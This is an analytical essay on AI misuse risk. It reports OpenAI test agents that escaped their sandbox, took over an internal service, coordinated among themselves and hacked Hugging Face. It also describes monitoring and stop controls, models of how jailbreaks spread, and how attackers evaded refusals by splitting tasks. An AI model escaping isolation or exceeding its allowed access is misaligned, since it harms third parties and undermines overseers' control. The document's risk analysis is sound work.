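|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training got unauthorised internet access | A team noticed some of this, but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not realise its significance |
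| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | |
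| 19–20 July | A security alert led staff to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests and contacted Hugging Face |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. At Salem in 1983, staff similarly overlooked the first failed shutdown, and the plant returned to service with the same fault.

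The early July repairs dealt with the weaknesses OpenAI had found. The company restarted the tests before it understood that the agents were cooperating and could look for other weaknesses. By then it had evidence that its compensating measure could fail, and the safeguards that measure compensated for were still off. It would have been safer to keep the tests paused until someone had explained the agents' behaviour as well as repaired the service.

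OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have seemed unlikely beforehand, but some of those conditions were common in the test. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (about 22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents had also learned to use unofficial channels during training.

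Stopping the models took time as well. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version. Even a company that keeps every copy of a model on its own computers may not immediately know where they all are.

The public account of the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. It asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore isn't an outside check on why staff let the tests continue in June.

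### Whether a faster response would have worked

OpenAI later expanded its monitoring and tested it on a recording of the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident, so staff would have had plenty of time to stop them.

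The result is encouraging, though a replay is an easier test than a new incident. OpenAI had already studied these agents closely and used what it learned to get better at recognising their behaviour. The recorded agents also couldn't react to being watched. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article, nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

The security tool raised an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the test continued. So even with the new alert in the replay, OpenAI would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it.

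A real incident in September offers better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. This is only one case, and escapes that the monitoring missed would not appear in OpenAI's figures.

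OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the new system on 29 October. Low-compute probes first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. Another AI model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and passes suspicious cases to an AI investigator that can read the full history. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares that history with network records before the system decides whether to alert a person.

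The probes may miss new kinds of bad behaviour. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI therefore sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the next stage of review. If the probes missed 50 separate instances of misbehaviour by an agent, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one still went to review, compared with 5% for a single harmful action. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer.

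In its August plan, OpenAI aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the teams on call are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is a considerable improvement on June, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

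On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four layers of protection: training models to behave as intended, sandboxing them, blocking harmful actions and monitoring what they do. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that models are trained offline and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

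If people have to give the order, those 35 seconds are a small part of the delay. Under the August targets, notification and investigation could take an hour before anyone uses the control. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than a day to get from their first escape to Hugging Face. It might not be fast enough for a more capable model, or for an attack whose tools the agents had prepared in advance.

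The stop control also has to work during the kind of incident it is meant for. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so agents with that level of access should not be able to disable it. OpenAI's report warns that models may attack the systems that control them, and recommends independent layers of protection.

### What the incident can show about misuse

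Because no person set out to cause harm, the incident can't help estimate how often people try to misuse AI models. It also doesn't show how well OpenAI's customer safeguards would withstand an attacker. OpenAI found that its production classifiers would have flagged the dangerous behaviour in the test, and its automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in preliminary experiments. But the agents had no reason to disguise their work from classifiers that weren't running, while a human attacker would expect classifiers and try to word requests to get past them.

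Responding to human misuse could also be harder. OpenAI ran these agents on its own computers, where it could read their reasoning and switch them off. A person misusing a model might do the most dangerous steps elsewhere, so the developer would see only part of the plan.

The incident shows what models with these abilities can do when safeguards are off and isolation fails. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and a person directing them could choose more harmful targets than a company that holds test answers. The incident therefore helps in judging how much harm misuse could cause, though not how often people would attempt it.

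The incident also exposes a gap in the low-likelihood argument. Before July, a developer could have reasoned that turning off the classifiers in an internal test was harmless because only trusted employees had access, so the rate of misuse was close to zero. Even if that estimate was correct, the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face. A classifier designed to stop human misuse may also be blocking harmful behaviour that starts with the model, and the number of malicious users doesn't indicate how often that behaviour will occur.

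## Whether misuse is rare in the way an accident is rare

Missing concrete shields on some of a nuclear plant's pipes don't make a tornado more likely to hit the plant. But what attackers know about an AI safeguard can affect whether they try to get past it. The hypothetical case of attempts to cause mass death with an AI model has so far left out this effect, because the rate is fixed at one attempt every 20 years whether or not the safeguard works.

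### How a weak safeguard can attract attempts

A safeguard that works can deter people from trying. In January 1973, US airports began screening all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. Hijackings of US airliners fell from more than twenty in 1972 to very few in 1973, although an agreement with Cuba to prosecute or return hijackers probably also helped. Someone who saw only the 1973 figures might have concluded that hijacking was too rare to justify the metal detectors.

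An AI developer could make the same mistake. People who expect a refusal and a ban may never type the request, so the developer's logs can't show how many people the classifier has deterred. Some of them may try if they hear that the classifier no longer works.

Attackers can also choose the weakest of several targets. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that after airports installed metal detectors, terrorists hijacked fewer planes but turned more often to other kinds of hostage-taking. Switching between AI models takes much less effort than planning a new kind of attack, and the state-backed groups that OpenAI banned were already using several companies' models. FAR.AI found that safeguards differ in strength, and the differences are large enough to make the choice easy.

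Suppose ten attackers a year choose between two equally capable models. Model A's safeguards let 5% of attempts through and model B's let 10% through, so all ten attackers choose B and one succeeds. The developer of model A sees no attempts and might conclude that its safeguards hardly matter. But if model A's safeguards weaken until half of attempts get through, the attackers will switch to A and five will succeed.

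The weakness in model A adds four successful attacks overall, because one would have succeeded on model B anyway. If 60% of attempts had succeeded on model B, the attackers would have stayed there, and A's weakness would have added none. Low marginal risk can excuse a weakness in one model only while an equally capable and less protected model remains available.

A jailbreak that works for one person may work for every customer of an AI service, because they usually all face the same classifier. A cracked pipe at one plant, by contrast, doesn't crack pipes elsewhere. An expert might need weeks to find a jailbreak that others can then copy in a minute, which is one reason Anthropic's severity scale includes a score for how easy a jailbreak is to discover.

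A published jailbreak can increase the number of attempts without any increase in the number of malicious people. Suppose 20 people a year would like to use a model to cause mass death, but only one in 400 such people tries because the rest expect to fail. That gives an average of 0.05 attempts a year. If the jailbreak persuades one in 20 to try, the average rises to one attempt a year.

### The invented case when attackers respond

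The table repeats the invented case and adds a column in which news that the safeguard is gone raises attempts to one a year.

| | Safeguard works | Safeguard lost, attempts unchanged | Safeguard lost, news spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Probability of success | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| Catastrophes per year | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.5 | 10 | 200 |
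| Deaths added by the loss | 0 | 9.5 | 199.5 |

The added risk rises about twentyfold (exactly 21 times, because without the loss there would still have been only 0.05 attempts a year). The developer could have been right that attempts were rare when it decided, and still have underestimated the harm by this much.

Publicity can matter more than how badly the safeguard has failed. A bypass that raises an attempt's chance of success to 1% would cause 0.01 catastrophes a year if everyone knew about it. A complete loss of the safeguard that nobody knew about would cause 0.001, a tenth as many.

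The time available for repairs also shrinks. With one attempt a year, the added probability of a catastrophe would reach one in a million after about 26 minutes without the safeguard, instead of 9.2 hours. A developer that bases its repair deadline on the rate of attempts should therefore use the rate it expects once people know about the weakness, unless it has good reason to think they won't find out in time.

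### How nuclear security rules treat attackers

As well as emergency pumps, nuclear plants have guards, fences and cameras. In 10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, the NRC defines the attackers that this security must defeat, which it calls the design basis threat. They are well trained, "willing to kill or be killed", and armed with automatic weapons and explosives. They may have help from an insider and may enter at several points at once. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, and for cyberattacks.

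The definition gives no frequency for any of these attacks, but information about real attackers can still influence it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regularly reviews the design basis threat and revises it when the threat changes, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The definition focuses on attackers who don't work for a foreign state, so a company doesn't have to be able to defeat an army. It still can't leave a hole in its fence on the grounds that nobody has attacked the plant in decades.

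An AI developer could write a similar description of the attackers its safeguards must stop. The description might specify their scientific training and budget, how many accounts they control, and how many weeks they will keep trying. The developer should also assume that the attackers have read every published jailbreak.

Engineers who analyse physical protection often write risk as:

risk = probability of attack × (1 − probability that the protection works) × consequence

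Analysts commonly set the probability of attack to one, which gives a conditional risk, the harm to expect if an attack comes. In a hypothetical case, the conditional risk is 10 deaths per attempt with a working safeguard, 100 with a bypassed one and 200 with none. These figures don't depend on how many people attack, so a developer can compare safeguards without estimating that number.

The NRC's operability test makes the same assumption, but companies can still cite the rarity of accidents when they ask for more time or for permission to leave a gap open. The security rules allow much less of this. The main one, 10 CFR 73.55 (*Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*), requires companies to maintain the ability to detect and stop the design basis threat "at all times".

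Paragraph (o) of the rule covers broken security equipment. A company must identify in advance how it will compensate for the loss. The substitute must provide equivalent protection and be in place within the time that the plant's security plan sets. For example, if a camera on the fence fails, the company may post a guard there.

The rule also requires a company to take compensating measures as soon as it suspects that someone has compromised a key or password, whereas a mere concern about a pump doesn't end the presumption that it works. The faster reaction makes sense because a thief who has copied a key will try to hide the fact, which isn't a problem with a broken pump.

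Companies may suspend security measures only when an emergency immediately requires it for public safety or when severe weather endangers the guards, not because attacks are rare. They must report any suspension and end it as soon as conditions permit.

Under the same standard, an AI developer whose classifier stops 95% of a fixed set of test attacks would need a substitute that also stops about 95%. Without one, it would have to block the affected requests until the classifier worked again, which would be expensive for a popular model. Cost is also a problem in nuclear security. *Methodology for Risk Informed Assessment of Physical Security Compensatory Measures* (Yadav, 2026) reports that security staff make up nearly 20% of the workforce at several plants. A single site can have faulty security equipment for more than 2,000 hours a year, and the traditional response is to post guards immediately.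 An NRC review found that companies sometimes posted guards when the rules didn't require it.

Yadav, of Idaho National Laboratory, proposes basing the deadline for a substitute on how much the fault weakens the plant's protection. Analysts simulate attacks on the plant with and without the fault, and the results determine whether the company would have to act immediately, within 36 hours or within 72 hours. The method allows more time for minor faults, but it doesn't use an estimate of how often attacks occur.

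Yadav tried the method on an invented plant with 12 perimeter sections and seven simulated attacks. Each attack's weight in the overall result is 1 divided by the probability that the defence works, minus 1. An attack that the defence stops 80% of the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it stops 95% of the time gets about 0.05. Weak points therefore count most, which is sensible if attackers look for them. Yadav lists a better way of choosing the weights as future work.

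In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed loosening many of its security rules to focus on "credible risks" (*NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, 2026). The full proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would halve response drills to two a year and drop the minimum of ten armed responders per plant. It would also replace the goal of "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", which the NRC considers equivalent in practice. The NRC rejects a "zero risk" mentality but would keep the requirement for equivalent substitutes.

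The proposal would exempt some plants from most of the requirements in 73.55. To qualify, a company would have to show that the attackers in the design basis threat couldn't cause a serious release of radioactive material, even if nobody at the plant did anything to stop them. Showing that attacks are rare wouldn't be enough. The equivalent for AI would be a model that gives attackers no significant help even without safeguards.

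The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the changes would make plants more vulnerable in order to save their owners money. The NRC estimates net savings of between $561 million and about $1 billion over 30 years. It extended the public comment period in July.

### When multiplying the factors gives the wrong answer

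The US Department of Homeland Security has to protect far more than nuclear plants, so it has to ask which attacks are likely. Several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect from terrorists have used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the likelihood of an attack, vulnerability is the likelihood that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm it does. These are essentially the three factors in the low-likelihood argument.

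The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that methods based on this formula can direct money to the wrong places. He objected, among other things, that the formula leaves out correlations between its factors, and that this omission can even reverse a ranking of risks.

Suppose a developer's safeguard works for 11 months of a year, and in the other month a bypass becomes public.

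| | Each of the 11 normal months | Month with the public bypass | Average over the 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 | 25 | 3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 40% | 4.25% |
| Successful attempts | 0.01 | 10 | 0.84 |

An analyst who multiplies the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gets 0.13 successes a month, or about 1.5 a year. The true figure is 10.1 a year, because most of the attempts come when the safeguard is weakest. A second developer that faced three attempts every month, with a constant 10% success rate, would have 3.6 successes a year. By the analyst's method, the second developer's problem would look more than twice as serious as the first's, even though the first has almost three times as many successful attacks.

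The analyst could correct this by multiplying the number of attempts by the share of all attempts that succeeded, which is 28%. But calculating that share requires records from the month with the public bypass, and a developer deciding what to do about its first serious bypass has no such records.

Attackers can also respond to decisions based on an estimate. If a developer weakens its biology classifier because it estimates that biological misuse is unlikely, the estimate may stop being true. Haimes (2011), in *On the Complex Quantification of Risk*, similarly treats a terrorist threat and the condition of the targeted system as interdependent.

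Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review how the Department of Homeland Security analyses risk. The review found that the department's analysis of natural disasters was mature but that other areas needed substantial improvement, according to Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010). This is probably partly because floods and hurricanes don't adapt to defences, and partly because there is better data on them.

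The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) recommended keeping the three factors of threat, vulnerability and consequences, but treating risk as a function of them, f(T,V,C), and recognising how complex each one is for terrorism. Unlike a simple product of three separate estimates, a function can allow the threat to rise with the vulnerability. The review also advised the department to build its expertise in social science.

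Cox's alternative is to predict how attackers would respond to each possible defence and then choose the one that leaves the least harm. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes his view that modelling attackers this way is practical for counterterrorism. In the example of models A and B, the developer of A would have learned from this method that attackers would switch to A if its safeguards weakened. However, the analyst has to assume what attackers want and how much they know, and real attackers may be badly informed or loyal to a method that doesn't work.

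### How few serious attackers there are

History partly supports the low-likelihood argument. Very few groups have tried to kill large numbers of people with biological or chemical weapons, and most have had little success. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s but killed no one. It did more harm with the nerve agent sarin, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

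The two best-known biological attacks in the United States were also much smaller than the catastrophe in the invented case. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to influence a local election. They made 751 people ill but killed nobody. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial.

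That scientist's skill and the desire to commit mass murder almost never occur in the same person, so a twentyfold rise in competent attempts is hard to believe. A published jailbreak doesn't turn people into trained microbiologists. If attempts did rise to one a year, but the newcomers were amateurs with a 0.2% chance of success instead of 2%, the added risk would be three times the original estimate instead of 21 times.

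But a model without safeguards might give attackers the skill they lack. If most would-be attackers in the past gave up or failed because they lacked expertise, the rarity of past attacks is weak evidence that attacks will stay rare when expert help is available. It is reassuring only to the extent that the model can't provide that expertise, or that other obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop them.

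People already misuse AI regularly for less extreme harms. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group got past the model's refusals by claiming to do security testing and splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks. US investigators said that the men behind two explosions in 2025, outside a Las Vegas hotel and at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, had asked AI chatbots about explosives. Only the attackers died. These incidents show that people planning violence sometimes turn to chatbots, though not that mass-casualty attempts are common.

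Secrecy can also keep a weakness unused for a while. If only the developer and one researcher know about a bypass, the number of attempts is unlikely to rise. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that the bypass becomes public, after which attempts rise from 0.05 to 1 a year. The chance that it is public reaches about 6% after three days, 45% after 30 and 84% after 90. Without the safeguard, the expected added risk is 1.8 times what it would be with no chance of a leak over a three-day period, and about six times over 30 days.

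Assuming a fixed rate of misuse may be tolerable when a secret weakness is repaired quickly, but the assumption gets worse the longer the repair takes. Nuclear companies also rely on secrecy and must protect their security plans from disclosure, but they still have to replace the protection they have lost. An AI developer has more reason to do so, because anyone with an account can keep testing a model until something gets through, while a stranger can't easily find out that a camera inside a nuclear plant has failed.

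Assuming that an attack will happen also has a serious drawback, because it doesn't help a developer decide which threats matter most. Suppose one weakness would cause 100 expected deaths per attempt, with one attempt every 10,000 years, and another would cause 0.5 expected deaths per attempt, with ten attempts a year. Setting the probability of attack to one makes the rare threat look 200 times worse, although the common one kills 500 times as many people per year on average. A developer that ranked its repairs this way would spend its time on attacks that almost nobody can carry out.

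Nuclear regulators can largely avoid estimating how often people will attack a plant, because every plant has to prevent the same kind of disaster. An AI developer with a queue of jailbreaks to fix has to estimate how often people will exploit each one. It can at least rank them twice, once by the current rate of attempts and once by the rate it would expect if the jailbreak were public. If a jailbreak ranks near the bottom of the first list but near the top of the second, the developer should fix it while it is still secret.

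## How well the likelihood of misuse can be estimated

A developer that ranks its jailbreaks by how often people would exploit them needs to know how often people make serious attempts at misuse. For common kinds of misuse, it can count the attempts. If it catches 100 attempted frauds in a month, it can estimate the rate of detectable attempts to within about 20%. Attempts to cause mass death are far too rare to count, so the developer has to estimate their rate from assumptions about who might try, how long they would keep going and how much the model would help them.

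*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most explicit methods for estimating the likelihood of misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, an imaginary developer has an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer has to show that, with the safeguards, the expected harm stays below a fixed threshold.

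The case covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice's project counts as an attempt only if the person works on it for more than two weeks.

### Measuring the delay that safeguards cause

Experts on the threat write a set of requests that an attacker would need the assistant to answer. A red team, a group the developer pays to attack its safeguards, then tries to get the answers. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). An evasion curve for each tester plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak, the curve rises steeply, because each further request takes almost no time.

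Testers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks if the developer kept banning their accounts, so it only tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

The curves are useful only if the testers are at least as capable and determined as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguard, dropping those who do much worse than the others, and hiring nobody with shares in the company. Testers could also search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets. The testers would continue after the model's release, when many more people start looking for weaknesses.

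This is a thorough way to find out how well a safeguard holds up under attack, but it gives no information about how many people will attack it.

### From delay to expected harm

The next step is an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would happen without it. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards reduce harm by making attempts take longer, so that more people give up before they succeed. The model needs these inputs:

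| Symbol | Meaning | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Average damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | How attackers are spread over the time t they are willing to invest | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, using tests of the model's abilities |
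| Q | Requests a novice makes per day to an unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, using tests of the model's abilities |
| E(r) | Time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests | Red team |

Four equations connect them. U is the uplift, R_none is the yearly harm with no assistant, and R_post is the yearly harm with the protected assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

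R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Each integral gives the average chance of success across attackers who invest different amounts of time. The last equation defines p_post, the chance of success with the protected assistant. Without safeguards, an attacker who needs r answers would spend r/Q days getting and using them. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) longer.

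The equation for R_none contains a slip in the published paper, which prints p_pre where the definitions call for p_none.

The invented case, with 0.05 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, illustrates the equations. Suppose a novice needs 600 answers and makes 10 requests a day. With an unprotected assistant, the project takes 60 days and then has a 4% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier fails. Half the attackers persist for 60 days, so the average chance of success is 2%. Getting past the safeguards for all 600 requests adds 120 days. Only one attacker in 40 would persist for 180 days, which lowers the average to 0.1%. With no AI, the project takes 300 days, one attacker in 400 persists, and the average is 0.01%.

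These averages give 10 expected deaths a year with the unprotected assistant, 0.5 with the protected one and 0.05 with no assistant. The uplift from the protected assistant is therefore 0.45 deaths a year. A developer using the misprinted equation would subtract 10 instead of 0.05, and the protected assistant would appear to save 9.5 lives a year.

The result is proportional to the number of attempts. If the experts estimate one attempt every 20 years but there is actually one every two years, the uplift is 4.5 deaths a year, and red-teaming would not reveal the error. The estimate of how long attackers persist matters almost as much. If one in 10 attackers, rather than one in 40, would keep going for 180 days, the protected assistant would cause two expected deaths a year instead of 0.5. The developer measures the delay carefully but multiplies it by figures that rest mostly on judgement.

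Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, such as a fixed number of attempts per year, but think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They also warn that too much caution causes false alarms and burdens AI companies unnecessarily.

### A universal jailbreak and the one-month grace period

Clymer and colleagues also use their model to estimate how quickly a developer has to react when a safeguard fails completely. They simulate many misuse attempts that start at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards worthless. From then on, each attacker continues from the point already reached, progressing as fast as someone with an unprotected assistant.

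With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. The hypothetical developer promises to improve its safeguards or restrict access within one month of learning that the risk is heading for the threshold, so its grace period is short enough. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and a real developer would replace it with the time it needs.

The NRC's limits on completion times apply to the risk that builds up over a whole outage. Clymer and colleagues instead check whether the yearly rate of harm has passed a threshold, so a developer could use the full month every time a new jailbreak appeared, as long as the rate stayed below that threshold.

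The result also depends on harm taking a long time to cause. In the worked example, a novice who starts on the day of the jailbreak needs 60 days to finish, so a developer that restricts access after 30 days will stop the attempt. But a novice who has already spent 120 days working against the safeguards has done two-thirds of the work and needs only 20 more days. Some risk therefore remains during the 30 days even when every attempt is long. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, 30 days would be far too long to wait. Clymer and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

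The developer's last resort in the simulation is to restrict access to the assistant, so the result applies only to models the developer hosts.

Finally, the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the rate of attempts, although news of a broken safeguard can attract more attackers. Suppose the risk starts near zero and rises steadily to the threshold over the three months. After one month, it would be a third of the threshold, and a jailbreak that tripled the number of attempts could raise it to the threshold. This would happen only if the new attackers could succeed within the month, which a novice who needs 60 days could not. Before using the simulation to set a deadline, a developer should rerun it with a higher post-jailbreak rate of attempts.

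### Estimates for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common, so their frequency ought to be easier to estimate than that of mass-casualty attacks. In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI published a general method and a first application of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) splits the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, then multiplies these by the chance of success and the damage per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack.

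They first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judged how the factors would change if AI could solve progressively harder tasks from two cybersecurity tests. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, language models were used to simulate the experts.

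The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 1, while quantities have no upper limit. One expert apparently ignored the starting figure and gave an estimate a third as large.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. When the researchers combined all the factors, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In two of the nine scenarios, AI with late-2025 capabilities seemed to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the original estimates.

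Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They published the figures so that other experts could say which ones they think are wrong. They also had little data on attack attempts, because attackers don't announce their failures and companies may hide an attack to protect their reputation or never notice it.

The SaferAI method also omits the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methods paper that more attackers would probably try as success became more likely. Experts can raise their estimate of the number of attackers when they consider a more capable AI, but the calculation doesn't raise it automatically when a safeguard fails.

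In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues used a similar calculation to compare AI companies' thresholds. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimated that public access to the most advanced models adds $67.9 billion a year to that cost, not counting the help AI gives defenders. They chose many of the inputs, including attack volumes and success rates, as illustrations.

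Despite this uncertainty, they draw one firm conclusion: public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm, a threshold they take from recent state laws. Their dollar figures are proportional to the total cost of cybercrime, and even at the bottom of the range the added harm would be about $13.6 billion. The result for access restricted to vetted customers is less certain, because the added harm is below the threshold on the central estimate but within a factor of two of it near the top of the range. Better data could therefore change the answer.

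### Why estimates for biology stop short

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological weapons, using casualties instead of dollars. They found the evidence too limited to set even a minimum numerical threshold.

None of the three factors is observable. The frequency of sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero in modern times, nobody has seen a complete attack of this kind succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. Using the observed frequency would give a risk of zero, however much the AI model could help an attacker, so Anterola and colleagues don't assign a value to the frequency. Experts can refine their guesses but have no such attacks to check them against.

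The chance that an attack succeeds is also difficult to estimate. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one. The result depends on whether attackers have more than one way through a stage. If there are three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the attacker has a 27% chance of getting through that stage. An analyst who considered only one route would underestimate the chance of completing the whole attack by almost a factor of three.

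Tests of how much AI helps have also given unclear results. In Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on a laboratory planning task as people without it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.97. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small and that the differences may be noise. A model might also have performed below its ability if it detected that the trial was a test.

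### A probability set as a budget

Some very small probabilities in safety cases are requirements rather than estimates. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) presents a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The case has to show that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, such as a death or a loss of more than $10 million, over three months of use.

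Barrett and colleagues divide this limit among the possible causes:

| Cause of harm | Share of the limit |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent secretly pursuing its own aims | 1 in 40,000 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |

The shares add up to 1 in 10,000, but they don't show how likely any of these harms is. For human malice, Barrett and colleagues leave the argument to a separate safety case on misuse, which is outside their project. They also list deriving the overall limit as an open problem. They add that in a real project, leaving misuse out might mean that the company had focused on the wrong risks.

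A budget like this is still useful because whoever writes the misuse case can use it to work out what they would have to demonstrate. It becomes misleading only if someone later cites 1 in 20,000 as the likelihood of misuse.

### What a record without attempts shows

A developer might support a low estimate by pointing out that it has never seen a serious attempt. Statisticians can judge such a record with the rule of three. If an event hasn't occurred in n independent trials, its probability per trial is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

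The rule comes from asking how high the probability could be before a clean record became surprising. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n when n is large. By the same reasoning, if serious attempts come at a steady average rate, three years without one rule out only rates above one a year.

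| Claim | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| The classifier fails on at most 5% of attacks | 60 test attacks |
| At most one serious attempt every 20 years | 60 years |
| At most a 1 in 20,000 chance of harm from malice in three months | 15,000 years |
| At most one serious attempt every 9,000 years | 27,000 years |

The last row gives the rate at which leaving the invented bypass open would meet the nuclear limit for a very small increase in risk. A red team could carry out 60 realistic attacks in a few weeks, but no company can wait 60 years to see whether anyone attacks. A developer can therefore give much stronger evidence that a safeguard works than that nobody will attack it.

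Even these figures are too favorable to the developer, because they hold only if it notices every attempt. If it notices only half, it needs a record twice as long. The figures also depend on conditions staying the same, but developers release more capable models every few months, and a classifier that deterred attackers may stop working.

Developers could pool their records. If ten developers each had six years without a misuse attempt, their combined 60 years would support an estimate of at most one attempt per developer every 20 years, on average. Individual developers' rates could still differ widely from that average, since attackers tend to choose the model that is easiest to misuse.

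Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. The bound is not very low, because thirty years without a successful attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a worldwide rate above one attack every ten years. In the invented case, a completely unprotected model causes one catastrophe every 1,000 years, so nobody could use such a record to tell it from a safe model.

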